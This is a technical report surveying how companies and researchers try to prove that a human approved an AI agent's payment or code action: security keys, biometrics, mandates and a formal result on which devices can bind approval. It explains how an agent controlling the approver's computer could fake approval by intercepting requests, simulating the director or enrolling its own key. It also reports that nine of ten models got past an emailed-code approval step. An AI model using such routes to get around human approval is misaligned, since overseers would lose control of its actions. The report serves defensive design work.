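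4. The director reads the request and rejects it, or approves it by tapping a YubiKey.
5. The system checks the key's response and releases the payment.

Besides large transfers, Kaul suggests requiring approval for payments to new recipients, access to highly sensitive documents, changes to critical software, and security measures that could take a system offline.

The separate request and the tap improve on a button in the agent's own browser, which the agent could click itself. Kaul argues that because agents hold legitimate credentials and act at machine speed, a company needs proof of who authorised a critical action, and a log written afterwards is not enough.

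Kaul also claims that the tap ensures the approver is physically present, ties the approval to a verified identity, and prevents anyone from replaying or remotely manipulating it. A fresh challenge prevents replay. Tying the approval to a verified identity requires a PIN or fingerprint as well as a tap. Protection from remote manipulation depends on where the director reads the request. If the director opens it on the agent's machine, they could be deceived as Bybit's signers were.

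The article doesn't specify what the YubiKey signs. If the signature covers only a fresh sign-in, then Auth0's records connect the tap to Vendor X and $500,000, and the proof is no more reliable than those records. If the challenge includes the payment details, the signature itself provides approval binding.

Auth0's *Secure human in the loop interactions for AI agents* explains that an agent can request authorisation and continue working while it waits. This is convenient when the director is in a meeting, but the agent might change the payment in the meantime, so the payment service has to carry out the version the director saw or request approval again.

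Kaul names no company that uses the combined system and reports no trial of it.

### What YubiKey 5.8 adds

On July 21, 2026, Yubico (2026) released YubiKey 5.8, firmware that it promotes for approving agents' actions as well as for logging in. Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics* shows that some of the features are ready to use, but one of the most relevant is not.

| Feature | Status | What it does |
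|---|---|---|
| CTAP 2.3 | Shipping | Updates the protocol between computers and security keys |
| Secure Payment Confirmation | Shipping | Lets a customer use a bank's passkey to confirm a payment on a shop's website |
| Enterprise attestation for 16 domains, up from two | Shipping | Lets a company recognise an individual key across more of its systems |
| Persistent PIN tokens | Shipping | Let software list the passkeys on a key without asking for the PIN each time |
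| WebAuthn signing extension | Preview | Signs whatever data an application supplies |

Enterprise attestation helps prevent the wrong key from being enrolled because it identifies the individual device, whereas ordinary attestation identifies only the model. The company can then refuse any key that it didn't issue to the director.

The signing extension is the feature that would most directly support approval binding. An ordinary passkey signature wraps the service's challenge in other data, and only software that understands this format can check it. With the extension, the signature is simply

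s = Sign(private key; m)

where m is exactly the data that the application sent. For the $500,000 transfer, the payment service could write an order containing the payee, the account, the amount and a nonce, and send its hash to the key. The director touches the key and it signs the hash. An auditor with the public key could check the signature years later with standard software, without help from Yubico or the payment service.

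With the simpler format, however, the signed data no longer contains the bit that records a touch. Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview* states that the owner must touch the YubiKey for each signature, but an auditor who sees only the signature and the public key cannot tell that they came from a YubiKey. The company would need to keep evidence of how it enrolled the key. The key still has no screen, so the director has to trust another device to show what the hash stands for.

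The preview also lets one YubiKey sign under any number of public keys. At setup, the YubiKey creates two key pairs and releases the public key from each. A server uses those public keys to calculate a new public key and a matching "ticket". When the YubiKey receives the ticket, it reconstructs the private key for that new public key, signs with it, and discards it. Nobody can tell from two of these new public keys that they belong to the same device. This protects someone who shows a digital identity card to several websites. A company checking its finance director's approvals has less use for it, since the company wants to know whose key signed.

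Yubico has proposed the extension for the next version of WebAuthn, but warns developers not to use it in production because the algorithm and its identifier will change. Some coverage has blurred the distinction between this preview and the finished features. For example, an article excerpted on the FIDO Alliance's website reports that Yubico "shipped" the ability to prove that a human authorised a specific action. Yubico's FIPS series, for customers who need keys validated to a US government standard, remains on the older firmware 5.7.4, which has neither the finished features nor the preview.

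Yubico argues for the new firmware on the grounds that companies must now control what users and agents do after logging in, and that developers should be able to add hardware-backed approvals without building their own cryptography. Its announcement quotes a digital identity foundation that is working with the signing feature, but it doesn't quote any company that uses the feature to approve an agent's actions.

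The wallet maker Foundation has an app for the Passport Prime wallet that shows the owner who is asking, the action, the expiry time and any warnings. The owner approves or denies the request on the device. The app keeps proof of approval separate from payment, so the owner can't unknowingly agree to one by agreeing to the other. As of July 2026, the app ran on a simulator of the wallet.

### A fingerprint on the laptop

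Tempo, which is building a blockchain for payments, uses a fingerprint check in its own daily work. Its engineers store and review code on GitHub, where an agent or malicious software may have a reviewer's working credentials. GitHub can verify that an approval came from the right account, but not that the person meant to give it. Da Silva (2026) writes in *Human Authorization in Agentic Workflows* that Tempo wanted a physical action that software could not perform, tied to one change and quick enough that engineers would not try to avoid it.

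It named the result Voight-Kampff, after the test for artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. During registration, the reviewer's Mac creates a private key in its Secure Enclave, a protected part of the hardware. The key works only after a fingerprint match, and it stops working if anyone changes the fingerprints enrolled on the laptop. A thief who learns the laptop's password and adds their own fingerprint therefore cannot use the key.

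A review then works as follows.

1. The reviewer approves a code change on GitHub, which continues to block it.
2. GitHub notifies Tempo's server. The server confirms that the review applies to the latest version of the change and creates a request that soon expires.
3. A program on the reviewer's Mac shows the repository, the change and the exact version of the code, and asks for a fingerprint.
4. The Secure Enclave signs the answer. The server checks it and tells GitHub that the review is complete.

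The signature in the last step is

s = Sign(private key; approval number, decision, device, time)

so it doesn't cover the code, or even the number that identifies its version. Tempo's server keeps the link between the approval number and the change. Before accepting a signature, it checks that the request belongs to that user, is still open and has not expired. It then writes the result to a table that nobody can later edit. This is a reasonable arrangement inside one company that trusts its own server. In a dispute between a company and its bank, however, a signature on an approval number would not show an outsider what the person had approved.

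*EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) is a draft that an individual submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it has no official standing. According to the draft, companies typically record a human approval as a click in a database that the operator of the approval system can change. It proposes a receipt that binds an enrolled approver's key to one specific action and that auditors and other companies can check without relying on the operator.

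Tempo's server allows each reviewer only one open request at a time, which prevents people from confusing two prompts. If a prompt arrives when the reviewer has not just approved anything, it also warns them that somebody else is using their GitHub account. But the prompt appears on the same laptop where an agent may be working, so the prompt's text is only as trustworthy as the software on that laptop.

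Voight-Kampff has the best evidence of actual use among these systems. Da Silva reports that Tempo now protects several kinds of action with it and plans to add more, but doesn't give the number of approvals or say whether Voight-Kampff has stopped an attack.

A developer who writes as embesozzi has built a working prototype of passkey approval inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When the agent attempts a protected administrative task, such as disabling a user account, a gateway checks the company's policy and pauses the task. A small program attached to Claude Code passes the gateway's challenge to a local script, which prompts the user for a passkey. The user approves in the terminal where the agent is already running, and the task continues once the gateway has verified the signature.

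Embesozzi argues that people lose much of the benefit of logging in with a strong passkey when they give an agent free use of the resulting session. Asking for the passkey again at each sensitive action restores that benefit. The article describes each signature as bound to the exact operation, but doesn't specify what goes into the challenge. The prototype handles the prompt and the challenge on the agent's machine. Skipping the browser makes approval faster, but it removes the browser's independent check of which website is making the request, so the user has to trust the local script.

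*Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company Token has introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents and that another company, Proof, is working on signed authorisation.

*Peer-to-Peer Presence Verification for Relationship-Bound Authorization* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes a protocol in which two people first exchange public keys in person, which makes it harder for a stranger to enrol a key. Later, either can send a nonce to the other's device. After a fingerprint or PIN check, the device signs the nonce and data identifying the current connection. This signed response does not cover a payment. Between these challenges, a temporary software key signs messages automatically, so an ordinary signed message does not show that its sender is still present. Rodriguez claims less than most vendors do, stating that the protocol does not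 claim to prove "biological humanness, legal identity, or voluntary action". The draft dates from April 2026 and had an expiry date of October 18.

### A face check

A face check can identify the approver more directly than a tap, but someone has to vouch for the result. On September 17, 2026, iProov (2026), a British company that sells face verification, published the Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS) and invited others to examine and implement it. McConvey (2026), in *iProov's experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents*, describes it as a way to bind "a provider's assertion of human presence and approval" to a machine-readable action.

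For the $500,000 transfer, the machine-readable action would be the payee, account and amount in a fixed format that software can compare exactly. The provider would be the company that checked the director's face. The payment service would receive that company's statement, whereas a security key supplies a signature from the director's own device. After a false match or a mistake at the provider, the statement would be wrong about the person even though it was correctly bound to the payment.

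An older iProov document describes a face check in which the screen lights the user's face with a sequence of colours. The sequence is chosen for that occasion and acts like a nonce. The software checks that the face matches the one on file, that the light reflects as it would from skin, and that the check is taking place now. These are iProov's own claims, and a company would want independent tests before relying on them for large payments, particularly if the camera is on the agent's machine.

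HAPS is experimental. According to Gadgets Magazine's *iProov publishes HAPS framework for human approval of AI agent actions* (2026), the release consists of procedural rules, test cases and a partial implementation in the programming language Rust, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. On October 22, iProov (2026) launched an approval service that it calls the first to comply with HAPS. The service connects to agentgateway and Cerbos, two products that control what agents may do. Since iProov wrote the specification and built this service, a second company's implementation would better test whether the rules are clear and complete.

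iProov's case is mainly about accountability. Biometric Update's *iProov warns of accountability vacuum with rise of autonomous AI agents* reports the company's warning that businesses face legal, financial and ethical risks if they lack a timestamped record that ties an agent's action to a verified identity.

### Proof that some human is behind the agent

World, an identity and cryptocurrency project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gives each person a World ID, which lets them prove to a website that they are a unique human. To get the most secure kind, a person looks into a device called the Orb, which scans the iris and turns the scan into an encrypted code, according to The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity's AgentKit verifies humans in AI commerce*.

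In March 2026, World released a test version of AgentKit. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* explains that a verified person can use it to delegate their World ID to an agent, which can then prove that it acts for a unique human. The kit works with x402, a payment protocol for agents from Coinbase and Cloudflare. World later opened AgentKit to individuals. According to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans*, they need a World ID, World's app and a supported agent such as Claude Code or Codex. The user connects the ID, generates an API key (a secret string that identifies a program to a service) and links the agent.

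World argues that websites often have no reliable way to confirm that a real human approved an agent's actions, according to AI News' *World ID expands human verification for AI agents and apps*. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, an engineer at the World Foundation makes the broader claim that it is extremely difficult to reason about accountability among agents without proof of a human. Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility* asks whether anyone knows the meaning of World's slogan for the kit, "programmable proof of unique human".

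A shop that limits each customer to two concert tickets can use World ID's proof of a unique human to stop one person from buying more through a thousand agents. But the finance director's payment service needs to know that a particular person approved a particular payment. The proof doesn't show this, because any employee or thief with a World ID also counts as a unique human. The iris scan also took place at enrolment, perhaps months earlier, and delegation lets the agent act when its owner is absent.

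World has since moved closer to approvals. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World's tools for banks combine liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera, with cryptographic credentials and agent verification. A liveness check during a transfer would be much more recent evidence than an old iris scan. The bank would still need to confirm that the person is the account holder and tie the result to that transfer.

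### Signing limits in advance

The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google developed, lets a buyer approve limits beforehand in case nobody is available to approve a purchase when the agent makes it. It uses signed permissions called mandates. A Checkout Mandate authorises the agent to buy something, and a Payment Mandate authorises it to pay.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two modes. In "Human Present" mode, the shop signs the final basket, and the buyer sees it and signs both mandates. Each mandate contains a hash of the signed basket, so the mandate is valid only for those goods at that price.

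In "Human Not Present" mode, the buyer signs open mandates that set limits and contain the agent's public key. The agent later finds a suitable basket and signs closed mandates for it with its own key. The shop and the payment companies check both sets of signatures and compare the basket with the limits. If the buyer allowed up to $600 for a laptop, a basket costing $620 fails the check.

The buyer therefore signs the limits, and the agent signs the purchase. This is sensible for buying a laptop. For the $500,000 transfer, it would mean the director had approved a range of possible payments and the agent had chosen one. The director may have been present when signing the mandate, but the signature is not evidence that the director was present when the money moved.

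The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. The screen where the buyer consents must not depend on a language model, and ordinary deterministic software must carry out every check. Open mandates should expire as soon as the task allows. An agent also may not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one. This is meant to prevent several purchases with one permission, but it relies on the agent to comply, so shops and payment companies have good reason to keep their own records of used mandates.

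The specification also lets the other parties rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the buyer's own credential. The signature then shows that the provider vouches for the buyer's consent, which is weaker evidence of approval than a signature from a key that only the buyer can operate.

AP2's designers argue that today's payment systems assume a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website and cannot show whether an agent had permission or who is responsible for a mistake. The version 0.2 specification doesn't report how many shops or banks use AP2. The Universal Commerce Protocol blog's *Agent Payments Protocol* reports that the FIDO Alliance took over development of AP2 and Mastercard's related Verifiable Intent in May 2026.

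### A flag for each human approval

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, November 2026) proposes combining limits set in advance with fresh approval for the riskiest actions. The agent never holds its own keys. A separate program keeps them in secure hardware and signs the agent's requests only if they fall within a mandate. The approver signs the mandate with an ordinary passkey, using the mandate's hash as the challenge.

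Every request the program signs contains the service's address and nonce, the mandate's hash, a counter and the action. It also has two one-bit flags, which replace the presence and verification flags in an ordinary passkey signature.

- *mb* means that the agent is acting within its mandate.
- *ha* means that a human approved this specific action.

A compromised program could set *ha* falsely, so the flag doesn't count on its own. The request must also include the approver's passkey signature, made with the challenge

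c = H(address, N, mandate, counter, action, …)

where H is a hash function and the dots stand for the request's remaining fields.

Suppose the director signs a mandate that lets the agent pay known suppliers up to $10,000 and requires fresh approval for anything larger. The agent can then pay a $5,000 invoice with *mb* alone. For the $500,000 transfer, the program sends a summary to the director's phone, and the director approves it with a passkey. The payment service can check for itself that the signature covers this transfer. The agent cannot reuse the signature for another transfer, because the nonce and the counter will have changed.

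Of the systems for agents described here, this one specifies most exactly what an approval signature should cover, and it works with passkeys that people already have. However, Ganesan has not built a full version or measured anything, and the security analysis is informal. It excludes attackers with administrator access to a developer's computer and approvers who knowingly accept a harmful action. Ganesan also says researchers need to study whether people read such prompts carefully.

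To support the design, Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to other software, which found that 88% need credentials and 53% rely on fixed keys or tokens. The proposal also works through five real incidents, including Shai-Hulud, a worm that stole developers' publishing tokens and used them to insert itself into the software packages they maintained. Ganesan did not test the design against the worm but plausibly expects it would have blocked the attack, since the worm could not have supplied a passkey approval for each new release.

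### Official guidance

Official guidance on agents' identities is at an early stage. Ganesan reports that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has begun a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and lists a concept paper and a summary of public comments from 2026. NIST's finished authentication rules, which concern people signing in, are useful for choosing a security key but do not specify what a person's signature must cover when an agent requests approval. The FIDO Alliance has formed working groups on authentication for agents and on delegated purchases, and their work may settle some of these questions for the industry.

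### Distance

No product or proposal described here securely measures the approver's distance. Yubico's feature list for version 5.8 includes no distance measurement. Tempo relies on the fingerprint reader being near the laptop, which is sound if the reader is built in, but its server doesn't measure the laptop's location. When vendors write that an approver is "physically present", they mean somebody touched a device or passed a biometric check.

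Most of these designs would gain little from measuring distance. The IBM, Auth0 and Yubico system sends its request to the director wherever the director is. Ganesan's design is meant to work when the agent runs in a remote data centre and the approver has a phone somewhere else, so requiring the agent and approver to be close together would reject legitimate approvals. Distance would matter if a company required the director to approve large payments from a particular office or secure room. The company would then have to add a separate ranging system and bind its result to the same approval, because a distance measured for one request does not show who approved another.

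## Which devices can prove a human approved, 2015 to 2026

Most approval systems for agents depend on the approver reading the request on a screen that displays it accurately. Security researchers have proved that certain devices can give a service reliable evidence of approval even without such a screen, when the agent controls the approver's computer and can read, change or invent anything that passes through it. They have also proved that several popular devices cannot do this.

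### A person, a server and a compromised computer

Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer (2015), in *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication*, asked when a person can communicate securely with a remote server through a computer that an attacker controls. They had online banking and internet voting in mind. Their model can also include a trusted device, such as a card reader or a printed list of codes. The attacker can read and alter everything that goes through the computer, but not what passes directly between the person and the device.

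The person can read, type, compare messages and make up random values, but can't encrypt or sign anything unaided. The researchers put no limit on the person's memory, which strengthens their impossibility results because an arrangement that fails for someone with perfect memory fails for everyone.

They then worked out which arrangements of links allow secure communication. To send the server a secret message of their choice, the person must be able to enter it into the device, and the device must have some route to the server. Sending a message that the server can be sure came from the person is easier, and a device with a small screen and no keys is enough, as the $500,000 payment illustrates.

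1. The finance director types the payment into the computer, which passes it to the device.
2. The device displays the payment and a code, t = MAC(shared key; payment). Only the device and the bank hold the key.
3. The director checks the payment on the device's screen and types the code into the computer.
4. The computer sends the payment and the code to the bank, which repeats the calculation.

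If the director enters a $5,000 payment to a supplier but the agent sends the device a $500,000 payment to a stranger, the device displays the stranger's name. The director sees the wrong name and doesn't copy the code, which the agent can't calculate without the key. The agent can read the payment details throughout, but an approval doesn't have to be secret.

A sheet of paper also counts as a device in this model. In one kind of internet voting, each voter receives a sheet with a different random code for each candidate and types only the chosen code into the computer. The computer doesn't have the sheet's contents, so it can't tell which candidate the code stands for or replace it with another candidate's code. This works for a short list of answers fixed in advance, but it doesn't work well for payments. A code that means "approve" doesn't identify the payment, so an agent could attach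 it to a different one, and nobody can print a code for every possible payee and amount.

### What an approval scheme has to guarantee

In October 2026 Breckenridge and colleagues adapted this model to AI agents. Their goal, which they call "inalienable human-in-the-loop", is a human approval step that the agent cannot remove. The parties are the approver, the agent's machine, the service and, in some arrangements, a trusted device. The agent controls its machine completely but can't physically touch anything. The service is honest and carries out exactly the action it has accepted.

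Here, no parties share a secret at the start, whereas in the 2015 model the device and the server could already have a key in common. The service must first learn which key belongs to the device, possibly while the agent is interfering, so the scheme must also handle enrolment correctly.

A scheme needs two properties.

- *Completeness* means that if everybody follows the procedure and the approver agrees, the service accepts.
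- *Approval binding* means that the service accepts a proof for an action only if the approver saw a request for that action and approved it.

A service can be complete by accepting every message, or have approval binding by refusing every message, but it is difficult to have both properties. Approval binding must hold even if the agent starts as many requests as it likes, runs them at the same time, and chooses which ones the approver accepts. If a director has approved 50 small invoices, for example, the agent must not be able to use those approvals to produce a proof for the $500,000 transfer.

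The definition doesn't cover replay, so the service has to handle it, which it can do by putting a nonce in each request. The definition also can't guarantee that a genuine approval arrives, because the agent may block or delay messages. If the director approves a payment in the morning and the agent holds the signature until evening, the service can refuse the late signature only if the request had an expiry time.

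The service has to be out of the agent's reach. An agent that already has a database's administrator password can delete the data without requesting approval. To protect something on the agent's own machine, a company would have to put an isolated service in front of it.

### Why the agent's machine is not enough

No scheme can have both properties if everything between the approver and the service passes through the agent's machine. If a scheme is complete, then in an honest run the director sees the request for $500,000, responds as the scheme prescribes, and the service accepts. The agent can simulate the same run without the director.

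1. It intercepts the request before it reaches the screen.
2. It gives the request to a simulated director, a program that follows the prescribed steps and always agrees.
3. It sends the simulated director's answers to the service.

The service receives the same messages it would have received if the real director had approved. Because the scheme is complete, the service has to accept them, even though the director has approved nothing. Any rule that rejected the simulated messages would also reject the director's genuine ones. The jeweller in the mafia fraud had the same problem.

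The agent can get the password it needs to simulate the director. If the director chose the password on the agent's machine, the agent either saw it or replaced the director during enrolment and chose one itself. A password set earlier on a clean computer is safe only until the director first types it on the agent's machine. Basin and colleagues proved that secrets shared in advance can replace a device, but each secret works only once, so in practice people would read them from a printed sheet. Even a director who could compute digital signatures mentally would be no safer, because the agent could enrol its own key in place of the director's.

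This result applies to an approval button in the agent's own browser or terminal, and to a code sent to a mailbox the agent can read. In the experiments by Breckenridge and colleagues, nine of ten AI models got past an approval step based on emailed codes at least once, without any attacker encouraging them. Companies can restrict what an agent can reach, often effectively, but the approval is then only as secure as those restrictions, which a capable agent may find a way around.

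### Two protected channels

A trusted device helps if the agent can't impersonate the approver to the device or impersonate the device to the service. Breckenridge and colleagues proved that a complete scheme with approval binding exists if, and only if,

[P(device → human) or U(human → device)] and [P(service → device) or U(device → service)]

where P(x → y) means that the agent can't read messages from x to y, and U(x → y) means that it can't alter or invent them. In words, the device needs one protected channel with the approver and one with the service, and each must have the right kind of protection for its direction.

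If both parts of the first bracket are false, the agent can read whatever the device displays and fake the director's reply. If both parts of the second bracket are false, the agent can run a simulated device and get the service to register that device's key as the director's.

The researchers gave a procedure for each of the four channels to show that the condition is also sufficient. Either way of enrolling works with either way of approving.

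| Protected channel | What happens for the $500,000 payment |
|---|---|
| Device to service: the agent can't forge | To enrol, the device creates a key pair and sends the public key, which the service records. |
| Service to device: the agent can't read | To enrol, the service sends a temporary private key. The device signs its own new public key with it, and the service records the key that carries this signature. |
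| Human to device: the agent can't forge | To approve, the director reads the request, enters the payment on the device, and the device signs it. |
| Device to human: the agent can't read | To approve, the director reads the payment and a fresh code on the device and types both into the computer. The device signs if they match. |

The last procedure resembles the small-screen device of 2015. An agent can make the device display a payment to a stranger, but the code needed to approve it appears beside the stranger's name, where only the director can read it. The proof assumes that the agent can't guess a code, so a real device would have to limit attempts.

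The condition sets no limit on distance. The agent may relay the service's request to a device in another country and return the signature. This does no harm if the director can read what the request is really for before agreeing to it, which the customer in the restaurant fraud could not do.

### Screens, buttons and keys

Whether a device meets the first half of the condition depends on its screen and controls. A display is trusted if the agent can't alter or imitate it, and private if the agent can't read it. A screen can have either property without the other. For example, a phone screen may be trusted but not private, because the accessibility services that some phone agents use can read what other apps display.

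The approver responds using an ordinary touchscreen, a physical button or a physical keypad. Software can operate the touchscreen, since accessibility services can tap and type. Only a person can press the physical button, but it conveys only "yes". The physical keypad lets a person enter a whole message. The table shows which combinations provide a suitable channel between the approver and the device.

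| Screen | Controls that software can operate | Physical button | Physical keypad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trusted nor private | No | No | Yes |
| Private only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trusted only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trusted and private | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Pressing a button shows that the person agreed but not what they agreed to, so a device without its own screen needs a separate trusted display. If the device has a screen and signs what it shows, the press counts as approval of that text.

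A keypad can work without a trusted display because the director enters the payment directly into the device. The device must then interpret the entry in only one way, which British banks' card readers failed to do.

The second half of the condition depends on the device's private key. The service needs an attestation that the device created the key. Otherwise it can't distinguish a key in the director's device from one the agent generated in software. The real device's protection of its key doesn't help if the service may have enrolled a different one.

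### Which products qualify

Breckenridge and colleagues used these tests to classify currently available devices and their own phone app, Countersign.

| Device or method | Screen and controls | Private key | Can it prove approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman | Its own screen, buttons and keypad | Attested; owner can't extract it | Yes |
| Ledger Nano X, Flex or Stax, with a purpose-built app | Its own screen, with buttons or a protected touchscreen | Attested; owner can't extract it | Yes |
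| Ledger Nano X, using a key from the recovery seed | Its own screen and buttons | Attested; owner can extract it | Only if the owner is honest |
| Countersign | Phone screen and biometric sensor | Attested; owner can't extract it | Yes |
| Ordinary security key | A touch, but no screen | Attested; owner can't extract it | No |
| World app | Phone screen and an ordinary tap | Attestation available but optional | No |
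| Push-approval app such as Duo Mobile | Phone screen and biometric sensor | No attestation that the service can check | No |
| Authenticator app that generates codes | Doesn't show the action | Copyable secret | No |
| Texted or emailed code | Doesn't reliably show the action | None | No |

Security keys meet the second half of the condition but not the first. In Yubico's marketing, Kaul says that the tap provides "non-repudiation", clear proof that a specific, verified human authorised the action. Under the formal test, however, even a signature over the exact payment proves only that somebody touched the director's key, because the agent may have shown the director a different payment.

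Requiring a touch is still useful because it stops an agent from using a key left on the desk to approve a thousand payments overnight. The agent has to either wait until the director expects to touch the key or invent a reason for the director to touch it, and each touch produces only one signature.

The Talisman, a USB device that banks and other companies issue to their customers, shows that little would have to change, since it uses the same FIDO2 standard as ordinary security keys. The service includes the payment details in the challenge it sends to the device, the device displays them on its own screen, and the owner approves by entering a PIN on the device's own keypad.

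The Ledger result describes what the hardware can support, which Ledger's existing apps don't yet provide. The installed app controls what the device displays and signs, so somebody has to write an app that receives the service's request, shows it in full, and signs it with a key that the service can trace to a genuine device running that app.

Ledger documents a product called Agent Intent, in which an agent prepares a structured request and the owner later approves or rejects it on a Ledger device. The company's roadmap includes review on a trusted display and confirmation with a physical button. According to The Block's *Ledger unveils hardware-backed Agent Stack to prevent rogue AI transactions*, Ledger also planned to add "proof of human" attestation. The display and button let the owner check and confirm a request, but the service receiving the approval needs attestation before it can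 rely on them.

World's app can't prove that a human approved, for several smaller reasons. Software can make the tap that confirms a request. The app can also compare a live selfie with the owner's stored image, but only if the agent's machine requests it, and the proof doesn't record whether the check took place. A draft World specification would have the phone's hardware sign a record of whether it did. With this change and compulsory attestation, the app would qualify, but only for actions the service had registered beforehand. A company would have to register each combination of payee and amount separately.

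### Moving the request to another screen

The separate request in the IBM, Auth0 and Yubico system can make up for the security key's missing screen, but only if it appears somewhere the agent can't control. *Asynchronous Authorization* recommends the default, a notification in Auth0's phone app, which fetches the request's details directly from Auth0. If the agent has no control over the phone, the director can notice a changed payee there.

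Companies can also send these requests by email, which Auth0 describes as less secure. The approver opens a link in the email, then signs in and approves in a browser. If a director opens that link on the agent's machine, they approve on the screen that the separate request was meant to avoid.

Even when the phone is uncompromised, the service has to take some things on trust. Breckenridge and colleagues examined Duo Mobile, the best-placed app of this type, and gave it the benefit of the doubt about its screen and its use of biometrics. It still failed because enrolment displays an activation code on the computer, and an agent that reads the code can enrol its own key. The Android version would qualify for a service that trusted Duo if Duo checked attestations strictly and reported every approval honestly. But the service can't verify either condition, and Duo sends it only "allow" or "deny",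 with no proof that it could show to a bank or a court.

*FIDO2 With Two Displays* (Hackenjos, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheme that instead uses two devices and stays secure if malware takes over either the user's computer or their phone, but not both. The director enters the payment on the computer, whose key signs a challenge. The service then sends the payment to the phone, which displays it and, once the director confirms, signs it together with a second challenge. The service pays only if both signatures are valid.

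Hackenjos and colleagues proved with Tamarin that fraud requires control of both devices, provided that the user checks the details. If an agent on the computer changes the payment, the change appears on the phone. Malware on the phone can approve any payment but can't start one without the computer's key. However, the phone joins the account by scanning a QR code on the computer's screen, so an agent that already controls the computer could probably enrol its own phone, as it could with Duo.

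A working prototype relied on a WebAuthn extension that made the device display the transaction text and sign it. WebAuthn's second version dropped that extension, so current standards don't fully support the prototype.

A separate device may be unnecessary if the threat is a malicious web page. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, assume that planted text can mislead the AI model but that nobody has tampered with the browser or operating system. Their browser reads the recipient and amount from the form it is about to submit, not from the model's description. It displays them outside the web page, refuses the action by default, and checks it again just before sending it.

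In a benchmark of 24 scenarios, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without this card, depending on the model, and never succeeded with it. The system completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. These are strong results against the attacker that Irshad and colleagues considered. The card does not protect against an agent that can alter the browser, because that agent can also alter the card.

### An approver who wants to delegate

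These protections help an honest approver, but another approver may tire of the requests and want the agent to answer them. Someone might also approve a doubtful payment and later blame the agent. Breckenridge and colleagues call a scheme strong if it stops the agent from approving requests even when the human is willing to help it, and weak if it works only when the human is honest.

The difference is whether the owner can extract the private key. A Ledger owner normally keeps a recovery seed, a secret from which software can recreate the wallet's keys if the device breaks. If the owner enters the seed into software that the agent controls, the agent gets a copy of those keys and can sign any payment without using the device's screen or button.

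The possibility of a copy weakens the evidence even if the owner has kept the seed safe. The service can't check whether a copy exists, so a director who regrets a payment can always claim that the agent signed it. A strong scheme needs a key that can't be extracted and a device attestation that confirms this, because the service can't rely on the owner's word. The same Ledger hardware can hold both extractable and non-extractable keys, so a company has to specify which kind it will accept.

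As with terrorist fraud, a willing owner can't share a key that can't leave the device, but can still hand over the device itself. Only a biometric check at every approval would prevent another person from using it. The service also has to know whose device it enrolled. The formal model has only one human and one device, so it assumes that the device belongs to that person. In practice, a company could enrol the device in a session that it authenticated before the agent had any control of the computer. Somebody could also build a machine to press the buttons. The researchers leave this out, arguing that building one is a significant barrier and that the owner could hardly claim not to have known about it.

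Under a strong scheme, a director can still approve the $500,000 transfer without reading the request, but can't later claim that the agent took over the approval. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest that such proofs could help companies show that they comply with laws requiring human oversight, such as the EU's AI Act.

### Countersign

The researchers built Countersign to show that ordinary phones can meet the strong standard, so approvers would not have to carry another device. Its main logic takes about 800 lines of code on the service and 150 in each of the Android and iPhone apps.

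1. During enrolment, the service sends a challenge, and the phone creates a private key that its secure hardware will not release.
2. The phone returns the public key with evidence from Google or Apple that a genuine copy of the app controls it.
3. When the agent requests the transfer, the app displays the payment.
4. The director approves with a fingerprint or face, and the key signs the exact text on the screen.
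5. The service checks the signature before it releases the money.

Under the formal condition, the display only has to be trusted, because the biometric sensor acts as a physical button. The condition can therefore be met even though other apps on the phone may be able to read the approval screen. The sensor's readings go straight to secure hardware, so an agent that can tap the touchscreen can't imitate a finger. On Android, the app also refuses to proceed if another window covers the request, and iPhones don't let one app draw over another.

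Countersign's guarantees depend on the phone's operating system, which displays the text and links it to the fingerprint. Android Protected Confirmation would have removed this dependence if Google had not deprecated it.

Android phones provide better evidence than iPhones. Google's attestation shows whether the phone is running unmodified system software, and the secure hardware confirms that the key requires a biometric check for each use. Apple confirms that the app and the device are genuine, but not that the phone hasn't been jailbroken. Apple's attested key also can't require a biometric check, so the iPhone app creates a second key that does and signs it with the first. The service must then rely on the app's claim that the second key requires a biometric check, which is reliable only if nobody has tampered with the system.

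Attestation also describes the phone at only one moment. Countersign requests a new verdict from Google with every approval, but the underlying check runs when the phone starts, so it can miss a later attack. Apple offers no equivalent, and an iPhone compromised after enrolment may keep producing valid approvals. Every approval depends on trusting Google or Apple, and an outage at either company would prevent new enrolments on its phones.

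The prototype has no procedure for a lost phone. An owner who could read a backup of the key could give it to the agent, so the owner would have to enrol again with a new key or restore an encrypted copy held by a trusted party. Either procedure would need as much protection from the agent as the original enrolment.

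## What a present person does not guarantee, 2025 and 2026

If the finance director approves the $500,000 transfer with a fingerprint on a device that passes every formal test, the signature still doesn't show whether the director read the screen or who else was in the room.

### Approving without reading

Most of the evidence on attention comes from coding agents, which can ask a programmer for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, since most requests are for safe, routine commands.

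People's reports of their own care are not much help either. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Code review can miss a harmful action, such as a command that deletes data but leaves no trace in the code.

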